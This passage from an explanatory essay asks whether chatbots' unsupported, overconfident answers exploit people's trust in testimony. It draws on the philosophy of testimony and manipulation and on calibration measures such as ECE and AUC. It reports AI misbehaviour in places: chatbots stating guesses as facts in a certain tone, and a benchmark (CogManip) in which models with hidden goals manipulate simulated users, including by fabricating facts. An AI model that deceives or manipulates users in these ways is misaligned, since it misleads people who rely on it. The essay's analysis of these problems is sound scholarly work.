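# Unwarranted confidence in chatbot answers as exploitation of trust in testimony

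## Testimony, confidence and calibration: what the question means

A chatbot such as ChatGPT answers questions in ordinary sentences. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast quantity of text to predict how a piece of writing continues, and it produces its answers by the same process. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Mauritania and the chatbot replies, "It's Nouakchott." The answer is correct, but it comes without a source, and the user can't tell from the wording whether the model gave Nouakchott a probability of 99% or one only slightly higher than another city's.

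Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, distinguish three forms of answer to a question about the capital of Mauritania. "It's Nouakchott" is a plain statement, with no marker of certainty or doubt. "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" contains a strengthener, a phrase that expresses certainty. "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" contains a hedge, or weakener, a phrase that expresses doubt. Participants in their experiment relied on plain statements about as often as on answers with strengtheners, so a plain statement has to count as a confident answer.

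A user who knows nothing about Mauritania will probably believe what a chatbot tells her about it, even though she has seen no argument or evidence. She may be persuaded because the answer is phrased as one person would phrase it when telling another. If so, chatbots draw on a habit of trust that people built up with one another, and they draw on it just as much when the model is close to guessing. Some philosophers would call this influence manipulative even if nobody intended to manipulate; others reserve the word for intentional influence.

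### Telling, trusting and relying

Philosophers regard testimony as a source of belief, and they mean much more by it than statements in court. Robin Hill, writing in Communications of the ACM, takes it to cover any act of telling, spoken or written. People know their own birthdays because their parents told them, and they find a restaurant because a stranger gave them directions. Most of what anyone knows about history or medicine also comes from testimony.

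Philosophers dispute exactly what counts as testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out several definitions. Elizabeth Fricker's is the loosest, with no restriction on the subject or on how well the speaker knows it. C. A. J. Coady also requires that the speaker have the relevant competence and offer the statement as evidence to people who need it on an unsettled question. Jennifer Lackey distinguishes speaker testimony, which requires that the speaker reasonably intend to convey the information, from hearer testimony, which requires only that the hearer reasonably take the act as conveying it. Hearer testimony does not require a speaker's intention, so it could include chatbot answers, though whether it does is a separate argument. The loose sense is enough to state the question, since it covers any case in which a speaker tells a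 hearer that something is so and the hearer may come to believe it.

Testimonial trust means believing a claim because the speaker vouches for it, without having weighed the grounds oneself. If the user half remembers a map with Nouakchott on it, the answer might only jog her memory, and her belief would then not rest on testimony. Philosophers disagree about when belief based on testimonial trust is justified. Some require positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, while others require only the absence of reasons to doubt.

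Trusting a speaker also differs from relying on a device. An article in The Conversation about whether to believe ChatGPT illustrates the difference with an example. If you trust Roxy to water your tulips while you are away and she carelessly lets them die, you may rightly feel betrayed. If you rely on an automatic sprinkler and it fails to come on, you may be disappointed, but it would be a mistake to feel betrayed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* quotes the philosopher Annette Baier's usual formulation of the distinction, that trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed."

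*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most later writers discuss betrayal but neglect the milder idea of being let down, which is more useful for thinking about answers to questions. If a colleague tells you it is raining, and you later learn that she was guessing and happened to be right, what she said was true and she meant you no harm. According to the article in The Conversation, you would still feel let down, because in telling you she offered a kind of guarantee that she had no grounds to give. If you had relied on a rain gauge stuck at the correct mark, there would be nobody to feel let down by.

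Some accounts reject the line altogether. On what philosophers call risk-assessment views, trusting people means judging that the risk of relying on them is low, so Roxy and the sprinkler differ only in what can go wrong. Even someone who accepts the line will have trouble finding it in behaviour. Failing to check does not distinguish trust from reliance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of relying on a chair not to give way, and hardly anyone inspects a chair first. Full belief does not distinguish trust either. Richard Holton argued that relying on something requires only planning around the supposition that it will happen, which leaves room for doubt.

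A person relies on an answer when they act on it or adopt it, and they can do so with several different attitudes. Someone who writes "Nouakchott" into a crossword because a chatbot suggested it has relied on the chatbot. He may have trusted it as he would a knowledgeable friend, treated it as a gadget that usually works, or simply had nothing to lose by filling an empty row. This will matter for the experiments, most of which record reliance.

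### When confidence is unwarranted

An answer's wording can be too confident relative to the model's own probability that the answer is correct, the model's accuracy, or the support shown to the user.

A language model assigns a probability to each word or fragment that could come next, and researchers can use those probabilities to measure its confidence. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, took the probabilities that a model gave to the letters A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to one. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) instead measures how consistently a model gives the same answer over repeated attempts, and compares this with how decisive the wording is. A toy example in Steyvers and colleagues' paper shows how a user's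 confidence can exceed the model's. The model picks answer C with a probability of 0.46, and a user who has read its explanation puts the chance that C is right at 0.95.

Accuracy is a different standard, because a model's probabilities can themselves be wrong. Zhou and colleagues give the example "I'm confident the capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam" (the capital is Dodoma). One such error proves little, because a speaker who is properly 90% sure should still be wrong one time in ten. Brom (2026) writes in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that calibration is a property of groups of predictions and does not describe any single one. Showing that a model is overconfident relative to its accuracy therefore requires a batch of answers and a count of how many were right.

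The third comparison concerns what the user receives. An unsupported answer gives her no evidence or argument to inspect. The clearest examples come from an experiment in which Steyvers and colleagues had models remove every reason and leave only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Printing the model's probability next to the answer would correct the tone but add no support. Brom, who studies models that return such a number, takes up the maxim that a probability is not an explanation.

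Each fault can occur alone. Asked for 100 capital cities, a model could give each answer a probability of only 0.6, write "I'm sure it's" before every one, link to a government page that confirms it, and get 95 right. Its only fault would be wording that expresses more confidence than its probabilities do. This combination is plausible, since Steyvers and colleagues found one of their three models somewhat underconfident on trivia questions.

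Suppose a model assigns each answer a probability of 0.95, writes in the same tone, and quotes an atlas entry that names the city. It gets 70 out of 100 right because the atlas is old and several governments have moved since it was published. Its tone matches both its probability and the evidence it quotes, so only its record of right and wrong answers reveals its overconfidence.

The bare answer "It's Nouakchott" can be an example of the remaining case. The model may assign it a probability of 0.99 and be right 99 times in 100 on questions of that kind. Its confidence is then fully warranted, but the user has no way to tell.

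That last case is also the hardest to call a fault. Parents seldom show a birth certificate when they tell a child its birthday, and nobody thinks worse of them for it. Most ordinary testimony is unsupported in this sense, and listeners accept the speaker's word in place of support. Whether they can accept a chatbot's word in the same way is a large part of the question, and matching the chatbot's wording more closely to probability will not answer it.

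### Two measures and a worked example

Researchers mostly use two measures for numerical comparisons. They can apply both to model confidence and to perceived confidence, which is the probability a user assigns to an answer being right after reading it. Steyvers and colleagues call the differences between the two sets of results the calibration gap and the discrimination gap.

Calibration is the match between confidence and the actual share of right answers. Among all the answers that get a confidence of 0.8, about 80% should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), takes the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages those distances, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

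$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins, $|B_m|$ the number of answers in bin $m$, and $\text{acc}$ and $\text{conf}$ the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. A score of zero is perfect. The measure ignores the direction of the error, so a score of 0.2 may come from overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture. It also depends on how the bins are chosen, and Brom notes that it is too high when bins hold few answers.

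Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, whatever the scale. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC in some papers) is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_R N_W} \sum_{i=1}^{N_R} \sum_{j=1}^{N_W} \Bigl[\mathbf{1}(c_i > c_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(c_i = c_j)\Bigr]$$

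$N_R$ and $N_W$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, $c_i$ and $c_j$ are their confidences, and $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The half point for ties matters when many answers share the same confidence, as they do when they are all given in the same tone. Steyvers and colleagues' printed formula counts only pairs in which the right answer has strictly higher confidence, so it would give a person who rates every answer alike a score of 0 instead of 0.5.

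Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, all in plain statements. Its confidence is 0.9 on half of them and 0.5 on the rest, and its accuracy in each group matches its confidence. The user sees only the wording and reads every answer as 90% certain.

| Answers | Right | Model confidence | Perceived confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The model's confidence equals its accuracy in each bin, so its ECE is 0. For the user, all 100 answers fall in one bin, with an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7, so her ECE is 0.2. All of her error comes from the fifty near-guesses, because 90% was the right confidence for the other fifty.

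To calculate the AUC, we pair each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones, which gives 2,100 pairs. The model's confidence is higher for the right answer in 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs and equal in 45 × 5 + 25 × 25 = 850. In the remaining 125, it is higher for the wrong answer. Ties count as half, so the AUC is (1,125 + 425) / 2,100, or about 0.74. For the user every pair is a tie, so her AUC is 0.50.

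The difference matters in practice when she decides which answers to check. If she has time to check fifty and picks them at random, she will catch 15 of the 30 errors on average. With the model's figures, she would check the fifty doubtful answers and catch 25. If the assistant hedged on those fifty answers and she read the hedge as a 50% chance, she would match the model on both measures, even though the assistant would know no more about geography than before.

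ECE and AUC can't replace each other. If the user had learned from experience that this assistant is right 70% of the time, and gave every answer 70% confidence, her ECE would drop to 0 and her AUC would stay at 0.50. She would no longer overestimate the assistant, but she still couldn't tell which answers to doubt. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) point out in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* that any constant score equal to the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated.

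A model can also separate its right answers from its wrong ones well while being badly overconfident. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested models on medical examination questions and case vignettes, and found this pattern in Microsoft-Decision-1, which had an AUC of 0.811 and an ECE of 0.331. AUC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so inflating them all without changing that order leaves it unchanged. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUC for this reason, since the confidence that models report about themselves is often on the wrong scale. But a user who has to decide whether 90% means 90% needs the scale to be right.

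Several kinds of evidence bear on whether chatbots' unwarranted confidence exploits users' trust. Philosophical argument is needed to settle what counts as testimony and as manipulation. Measurements of models can establish that their wording is more confident than their probabilities or accuracy justify, but they involve no users and so cannot show influence. Studies of training can explain where the confident tone comes from. Experiments with users can show that a change in wording changes belief or reliance, usually on artificial tasks, but only those that vary the source and the reasons separately can distinguish trust in testimony from persuasion by argument. Records of real conversations and court cases show what people do when something is at stake, but not what they would have done if the answer had been hedged.

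## Can a chatbot's answer be testimony?

Lackey's hearer testimony requires no intention from the speaker, so it seems to include chatbots, but Lackey herself excludes them. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, quotes her view that people acquire testimonial beliefs from persons, who, unlike other sources of belief, have intentions, desires and motives. Whether that difference matters when a user reads a correct sentence and believes it depends on what makes being told something a reason to believe it. Philosophers have three main accounts of this, and each would require something different of a chatbot.

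### Why being told is a reason to believe

Reductionists treat a speaker's word as evidence like any other. If a stranger says that the pharmacy is shut, you have reason to believe her only so far as you have independent grounds for thinking that strangers are usually right about such things, or that she is. Their opponents, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, hold that testimony is itself a source of warrant, not reducible to warrant from perception, memory or inference. The difficulty for reductionists is finding independent grounds. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, points out that if your belief in a speaker's reliability rests on her own word, you still have to explain what entitles you to that belief. Other people's word about her helps only if you already have grounds for trusting them.

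On this account, a chatbot needs a good track record that the user has access to, but it doesn't have to be a speaker. Nobody owes belief to a speaker, just as nobody owes it to a thermometer. The trust involved is only a prediction, like trusting that a colleague is at work this morning, which is Faulkner's example in *Testimony and Trust*.

A chatbot's track record is hard for users to assess. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues tried to assess ChatGPT and Google's Bard, as they stood in 2023, using Alvin Goldman's list of ways a layperson can judge an expert. The list includes the expert's track record, her standing with other experts, and her interests and biases. Passing law and medical exams was an impressive record, but it showed little about subjects that were thinly represented in the training data, and users could not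 see which subjects those were. When asked in March 2023 when Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa, ChatGPT answered 1815, nearly three centuries after his death. In July it answered 1502. A user can compare an answer with another source, as Heersmink and colleagues recommend, but her belief then rests on the comparison rather than on being told.

The default-entitlement view requires less of the hearer, who needs no evidence about the speaker. Tyler Burge's principle, which Hinchman quotes, is that a person may accept anything that is presented to him as true and that he can understand, unless he has stronger reasons not to. Burge's reason is that an intelligible message indicates a rational source, and rational sources tend towards truth. The hearer loses his entitlement if he learns something that counts against the speaker, known in philosophy as a defeater.

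A chatbot would therefore have to be a rational source, or pass on the words of one. Heersmink and colleagues deny that a chatbot is a rational source. Its answers are as intelligible as anyone's, and Burge treats intelligibility as a sign of a rational source, but on their view the sign is misleading here. Someone could reply on Burge's behalf that the model learned from millions of rational writers, whose rationality comes through in its answers. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) accepts that a model trained on text inherits the products of people telling each other things, but argues that this history supports an answer only if the correction of errors against the facts survives training. The paper predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of a practice more consistently than the identity of the source or the considerations that would defeat a claim. If that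 is right, users get answers that sound like those of knowledgeable people, but lose the means of finding out who those people were.

Most users have by now heard that chatbots make things up, and Heersmink and colleagues grant that someone who knows this has a defeater. But knowing that some answers are false doesn't help her tell which ones are. She also doesn't wrong anybody by doubting them all. Burge's entitlement belongs to anyone who understands the sentence, so it would cover an eavesdropper as well as the person addressed.

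Hinchman thinks that this leaves out the most important thing about telling. He and Richard Moran defend the assurance view. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), Moran distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. A speaker who openly tells you something takes responsibility for its truth, and by doing so makes her words a reason to believe it. Ordinary evidence, such as footprints in the snow, shows that someone has passed whether or not he meant to show it, whereas the value of a speaker's words is "something publicly conferred on them by the speaker" (Moran, quoted by Sanford Goldberg).

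Hinchman imagines a man who plainly needs to know the time. A woman tells him it's noon, and he doesn't think she has given him even a weak reason to believe it. She is entitled to feel slighted. He could have ignored her without slighting her if he had only overheard her telling someone else, or if he had seen her bang her watch against a lamp-post and so doubted the watch. Hinchman uses this example to define telling. A speaker tells a hearer something when she asserts it intending him to gain a provisional entitlement to believe it by recognising that intention, and he does recognise it. This recognition makes the entitlement available to him, and he acquires it by trusting her. He might trust her and still not believe what she said, if he knows something she doesn't.

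On this view, then, a speaker can be owed a hearing that treats her word as counting for something. In return, she takes on an obligation. If the hearer challenges her and she can't produce a reason, she has misled him, and he in particular may complain. To show how much this obligation matters, Hinchman describes Stephen, who tries to avoid it. Stephen thinks that Anna has been cruel to her mother and knows that saying so will start a row. He muses aloud, as if to himself, that some of those remarks did seem a bit cruel. This gives Anna evidence of what he thinks without committing him to anything. Hinchman adds in a footnote that Stephen could be said to exploit his trust relation with Anna without inviting her to trust him.

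Another of Hinchman's examples bears directly on how chatbots phrase their answers. Someone claims that writers discussed the Liar Paradox long before St Paul. She may then tell you not to take her word for it and to look in Diogenes Laertius, or she may falter and say she isn't sure and might be mixing it up with something else. In his analysis, referring you to Diogenes withdraws her telling but not her assertion, because she still puts the claim forward but no longer asks you to believe it on her say-so. Faltering withdraws both. Sources and hedges are often offered as remedies for the same fault in chatbots, but on the assurance view a link refers the user to someone else's authority, while a hedge withdraws the claim wholly or partly. "It's Nouakchott" does neither, and if a person said it, it would be an invitation to trust the speaker.

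To earn trust of this kind, a chatbot would need to be able to address someone and answer for what it told her. In a later paper, Hinchman sets a stricter requirement, arguing that when we trust a testifier, we rely on her attitude to our relying on her. Philosophers dispute whether chatbots could have such an attitude, but few think current ones do. If they lack it, a user owes a chatbot nothing and insults nobody by checking all its answers.

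### Testimony, assertion or make-believe

Freiman identifies three assumptions behind the usual refusal to count chatbots as testifiers: a testifier must intend to testify, be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and be the kind of thing that can be trusted. All three can be disputed. Readers learn things from Sylvia Plath's diaries, which were published after her death and which she may never have meant anyone to read, so testimony seems not to require an intention to inform a reader. Plath did mean what she wrote, however, and most philosophers would not say the same of a chatbot. On responsibility, Freiman cites Goldberg's remark that when a computer gives out false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, never the computer.

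Elizabeth Fricker calls automatic station announcements "fake testimony" because they sound like a person making statements, but no person is making them. But she holds that a passenger who discovers this still has his basis for believing that the train leaves at ten past. This is easy to accept for trains, because people at the railway set the timetable and the machine reads it out.

Freiman proposes a separate category, AI-testimony, with three conditions. The output must state a proposition or allow the hearer to infer one. An AI must generate it and an algorithm must deliver it, with no human other than the hearer directly involved. The experience of receiving it must also resemble that of receiving testimony from a human, which is a matter of degree. A defibrillator's instruction to attach the pads doesn't qualify, because someone wrote the sentence beforehand. A text message from your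 brother that your phone reads aloud doesn't qualify either, because the testimony is your brother's. When a virtual assistant looked up the number of Covid-19 vaccine doses given by 21 June 2021 and answered "2,414,347,324", its answer did qualify, because nobody had thought of that sentence or decided to send it.

Ordinary chatbot answers meet all three conditions, and Freiman expects people to count them as AI-testimony. But classifying an answer as AI-testimony doesn't show that anyone should believe it. Freiman's full definition also requires the proposition to be true, because it describes how a person obtains knowledge. "Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa in 1815" meets the three conditions as well as the same sentence with "1502" does, but a user could not gain knowledge from it. Freiman assigns responsibility for such falsehoods to the people and institutions behind the system, and leaves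 how they share it to future work.

Some philosophers argue that chatbot outputs have no literal meaning, which raises a problem before the question of testimony. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that an output needs certain intentions behind it to have a literal meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have them. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, reaches the same conclusion from several theories of language. Some require the right causal links between words and things, others an intention to communicate, and others following a convention that one could have broken. Mallory still holds that someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and hears "Ouagadougou" has in some sense learned it.

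Mallory's solution is to treat a chatbot as a character in a game of make-believe, with software producing its lines. In Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, a prop is anything that makes it right to imagine something within a game, whatever its maker intended, so a banana could serve as Brutus's dagger. People sometimes play such games to learn about the real world. If you are told that Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot, you picture Italy as a boot and learn where the town is. A pocket calculator works in much the same way. It doesn't know the Arabic numerals, just as a chatbot doesn't know English, but we treat the marks on its display as an answer to our question, and we can learn arithmetic from them because they reliably match the correct sums.

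In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning statements into questions. His secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, began typing to it and soon asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum concluded that the program could induce delusion in normal people, and the literature has treated her as a dupe. Mallory defends her, arguing that if she had really thought she was talking to a new form of life, she would presumably have had qualms about switching it off at night. She was more probably like someone who cries at a play. Mallory accepts that some people really are deluded about chatbots, but denies that this is the normal case.

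Fictionalism explains how someone can talk to a chatbot without any false belief about what it is, but is less help in deciding how sure she should be afterwards. "Siri says the film is on at eight" presupposes that Siri said something, which is false outside the game. Mallory points to theories of meaning that remove this presupposition and keep the film time, but they don't obviously remove the character's tone. If the character was certain, the user may come away certain too. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* discusses a similar account by Ruyant (2026), and notes that the same words can be correct in the game, false about the world, and effective as an artifact at the same time. For Mallory, how much anyone can learn from the game depends on the particular system, its training data and how far outsiders can examine it, which leads back to the reductionist's request for a record.

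A narrower debate concerns assertion. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements: an entity must produce outputs whose function is to describe, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to continue text fails the first. A model trained further to give correct answers (fine-tuned) may meet the first but still fails the second. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) gives the reasoning in more detail. Users can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings may make some models sensitive to this tracking. Butlin and Viebahn think what is still missing concerns the loss of credibility. Retraining a model on users' complaints comes close to a sanction if a sanction need only change later behaviour. It looks more like repair if the loss of credibility has to matter to whoever suffers it, as it matters to a doctor whose patients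 stop coming.

"I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" is partly a statement the model makes about itself, and such statements raise a separate problem. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced the stock sentences in which chatbots deny being conscious and found that they were almost completely absent from the mass of text on which the models first trained, but dense in the small set of example dialogues used later. She concludes that such statements can be evidence of what they report only if they meet two conditions from the epistemology of testimony, reference and causation. The same test could apply to "I'm sure". If the phrase comes from the example dialogues, and the probability the model assigns to its answer plays no part in producing it, then the phrase is evidence about the dialogues but not about whether the answer is correct.

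### Drawing on trust without being a speaker

If the sceptics are right that no chatbot testifies, it may seem that chatbots can't exploit trust in testimony. On this view, a user who believes a false answer is like a driver misled by a faulty fuel gauge, and talk of trust is out of place.

The inference fails because trust is an attitude of the hearer, who can have it even when there is no testimony to trust. If you send the money requested in a forged letter from your brother, you do so because you trust him, though the letter contains no word of his. Heersmink and colleagues similarly say that chatbot responses "have the appearance of testimony, without being such". People judge testimony by different standards from those they apply to statistical computations, so output that looks like testimony can lead them to misplace their trust. The assurance view can accommodate this with a small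 amendment. *Understanding that We're Getting Told* argues that telling is not itself giving evidence, but that listeners still use evidence to work out whether a speaker is assuming authority for her words. Such evidence can mislead, and a fluent first-person answer to a question you have just asked is highly misleading.

Accounts of testimony differ on what goes wrong for the misled user. For a reductionist, she has followed a sensible rule. People who don't know something usually hesitate, so a person's assured reply is some evidence that he knows. If a chatbot sounds assured whatever probability it assigns to its answer, its assurance is not such evidence. Heersmink and colleagues add that smooth, confident and articulate phrasing can trick users into thinking that they have positive reasons for belief. On Burge's view, the user relies on an entitlement to believe what she is told, but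 the ground for that entitlement is missing. On the assurance view, she accepts a guarantee that nobody gave, and she will find this out only when she asks someone to honour it.

The comparison with the forged letter is limited because the letter has a forger. Walton imagined cracks in a rock that happened to spell out the beginning of a story. If the cracks spelled "bridge unsafe" and a walker turned back, he would have trusted a speaker who didn't exist, and it would be odd to say that anyone had exploited him. Chatbots fall between the rock and the letter. Nobody composed the answer about the Mona Lisa, but people decided that the program should converse, say "I" and sound helpful. Heersmink and colleagues advise developers against designs that confuse users about whether they are dealing with an instrument. The question for the view of manipulation as carelessness is whether such design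 decisions can lead to exploitation without any intention to deceive.

The objection still holds for some users. Mallory's ticket-buyer knows that the booking system isn't a clerk and plays along to get his ticket. Heersmink and colleagues allow that some people don't project human qualities onto chatbots. Someone who consults a chatbot as she would a gauge, because it has mostly been right before, gives it no testimonial trust, and an overconfident answer misleads her as a badly marked dial would. Experiments are needed to find out how many users are like that. Asking them whether they think the chatbot is a person wouldn't settle it, because people can know it isn't one and still respond as if it were, just as theatregoers respond to a death on stage that they know isn't real.

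One can also set aside the question of whether chatbots testify. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) applies the conditions of trustworthy testimony to AI systems without ascribing beliefs or intentions to them. It requires competence and responsiveness to the situation and needs of the people who depend on the source. It also adopts the philosopher Edward Craig's idea that a good informant gives some detectable sign by which the inquirer can judge whether to rely on it. A source can be right on average and still not recognise where it is unreliable. An assistant that phrases all its answers alike would fail to give such a sign, whether or not its answers are testimony.

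### Whether the company vouches

The speaker behind a chatbot's answer may be a person or company rather than the chatbot itself. Freiman describes a common view on which trust in technology is trust in people, so that trusting a bridge means trusting those who built it and those who maintain it. Butlin and Viebahn similarly consider AI systems that generate proxy assertions for human agents. If a company stands behind its chatbot's answers, then a user who trusts them is trusting the company, and can complain to it if they are wrong.

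Hinchman's definition has to be stretched somewhat to count a chatbot's answer as the company's testimony. Telling requires an intention towards a particular hearer about a particular claim, and nobody at the company intended this user to believe anything about Nouakchott. But people can vouch in advance for things they haven't heard, as a shopkeeper does when she promises to honour whatever price her assistant quotes you. A retailer is in much the same position when its chatbot answers questions about its returns policy, and some customers have gone to court to hold companies to such answers.

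A general-purpose chatbot is a harder case because its maker would have to vouch for answers on every subject. Heersmink and colleagues take up Jumbly Grindrod's idea of an "epistemic responsibility gap". For most instruments, some expert understands the workings well enough to assure everyone else that the instrument works properly, but they argue that nobody could give such a blanket assurance for ChatGPT or Bard. They hoped that research into how models work internally would narrow the gap.

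A company may also decline to vouch for its chatbot's answers by putting a notice under the text box that asks users to check important information. This is like telling someone to look in Diogenes Laertius, except that the notice names no book. The notice covers every answer, but each answer still reads like something a person has told you. The company can fairly say that it warned people, but Heersmink and colleagues doubt that such general warnings are enough, because the chatbot's "I" keeps suggesting that someone is there.

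## When does an unsupported confident answer manipulate?

A notice asking users to check important information limits what the company vouches for, but whether the chatbot's answers manipulate anyone depends on what manipulation is. Shakespeare's Iago feeds Othello false clues until Othello believes that his wife is unfaithful, and any theory has to count that as manipulation. Theories disagree about a chatbot that states a guess as a fact, because the user may end up with a groundless belief even though nobody set out to mislead them.

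### Influence without regard for reasons

*(Online) Manipulation*, by the philosopher Michael Klenk, defines an action as manipulative when the manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals any reasons there may be for it. Roughly, the manipulator would have used the same method even if it had shown the person no reason to respond that way. The manipulator need not be conscious of this.

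Klenk first called this careless influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), he now prefers "indifference", because "careless" suggests laziness, and many manipulators plan as carefully as Iago did. He also loosened the first condition: influence still needs a goal, but the goal can be the function of a design instead of somebody's intention. For example, a subscription page that makes it hard to cancel has the function of locking customers in, whatever its designers intended. This looser version can apply to software, and it is the one relevant to the view of manipulation as carelessness.

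On this view, a chatbot can manipulate people even if its company cares about accuracy. Klenk notes that parents and designers of government "nudges" often care whether people have good reasons to act, but choose whatever method works best instead of one that shows people those reasons. A company could likewise work hard to make its chatbot's answers true and give no thought to what their tone conveys. A chatbot can also manipulate people while giving them reasons. Klenk borrows from Moti Gorin the case of a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she thinks arguments will win the election. If she would have used slogans had they worked better, she is manipulating voters. A chatbot that cites sources only because people like the look of citations would be manipulating them in the same way.

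It also doesn't matter whether the resulting belief is true. Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022) gives the example of an Othello whose wife really had been unfaithful. He could still complain that he came to a true belief in a bad way. A user who correctly believes that the capital of Mauritania is Nouakchott could in principle make the same complaint.

Klenk doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition, and he suspects that it is often permissible, as when parents manipulate young children. Someone who accepts his account and concludes that chatbots manipulate still has to show that the manipulation is wrong.

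### Accounts that require more

Many writers take manipulation to be hidden influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, whom Klenk takes as the leading defenders of this view, describe it as influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review of research, reports a similar distinction between manipulation, which is influencing people to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion, which uses honest and rational arguments. An unsupported answer doesn't fit either category well. A user who asks a chatbot for the capital of Mauritania gets no argument, but she knows that the chatbot is telling her the answer. She can't see the probability the model assigned to that answer, so whether it manipulates her depends on what has to be hidden for influence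 to count as manipulation.

Klenk objects to the view that manipulation must be hidden. In one of his examples, Zaire, an expert in online advertising, hadn't planned to have children. As she nears thirty, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows how the targeting works and what the advertisers want, but she starts to doubt her plans anyway. A user who has read that chatbots sound equally sure of everything, but still finds the tone convincing, would be in Zaire's position. Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, an influence stops being manipulation once the victim sees through it, which makes the victim partly responsible for preventing it. For chatbots, the hidden-influence view favours warning users, while Klenk would look first at why the product talks as it does.

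A second family of accounts defines manipulation by its effect on the target's reasoning. Cass Sunstein calls an action manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. An unsupported answer fits this definition, but so does a parent telling a child when the child was born. Klenk's *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024) uses testimony as a counterexample, because people often accept what a credible source tells them without consciously deliberating, and this is unlikely to be manipulation. Klenk adds that peer pressure and charm can manipulate people without bypassing their reason.

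Robert Noggle argues that manipulation requires an intention to trick. The manipulator tries to make the target violate a norm of belief, desire or emotion, as a scammer does by posing as a relative who needs money. His account covers people who use chatbots to write scam messages, but not a chatbot's own confident guess, because nobody intended the user to believe it. Klenk thinks this leaves out too much. He describes a site owner who lets software test several versions of a web page on visitors and automatically keep the most effective one. That version may contain a dark pattern, a design that steers users against their interests. The owner wanted sales and never meant to trick anyone, but Klenk holds that she may count as acting manipulatively because she was indifferent to how the page got its effect.

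Tests of chatbot manipulation can assign the model a goal. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models a hidden objective and a description of the user's weaknesses, and had each model converse with a simulated user in 1,000 scenarios. One of its 15 strategies, fabrication, covers non-existent, forged or unverifiable facts that the model offers "to support its own goals". A language model acting as judge also read the tested model's private reasoning for signs of a plan. Fabrication was rare, averaging below 1 on a scale of 10, but it was associated with some of the steepest drops in the simulated users' resistance. The scale could apply to an unsupported answer in ordinary use only if someone first identified a goal that the answer served. The drops are also weak evidence about people, because the simulated user was a model instructed to waver some of the time when the assistant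 hit a weakness.

### The exploitation argument

Someone who accepts the carelessness view could argue against unsupported confident answers like this:

1. Among people, a confident tone signals that the speaker has grounds for what she says.
2. Hearers reasonably act on that signal.
3. A chatbot produces the tone whether or not it has grounds.
4. So a user who believes an unsupported answer because of its tone gets her belief through the signal and not through reasons.
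5. Influence that produces belief in this way, without regard for the person's reasons, is manipulative.
6. So unsupported confident answers manipulate the users who believe them because of their tone.

The claim about tone among people is the easiest to defend. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) derives it from Paul Grice's rules of cooperative conversation, one of which is to say only what you believe and have adequate evidence for. Horoscopes and market traders are exceptions, because they sound certain but few people infer much from it. Chatbots, however, answer as people do in ordinary conversation, where the rule applies.

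How much the tone tells a hearer depends on the speaker's habits. If a friend hedges when she is unsure, her plain statement tells you that she is sure. If she never hedges, a plain statement tells you nothing about how sure she is. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Write odds for the chance that an answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. Then

$$\text{odds}(\text{right} \mid \text{plain}) = \text{odds}(\text{right}) \times \frac{P(\text{plain} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{plain} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

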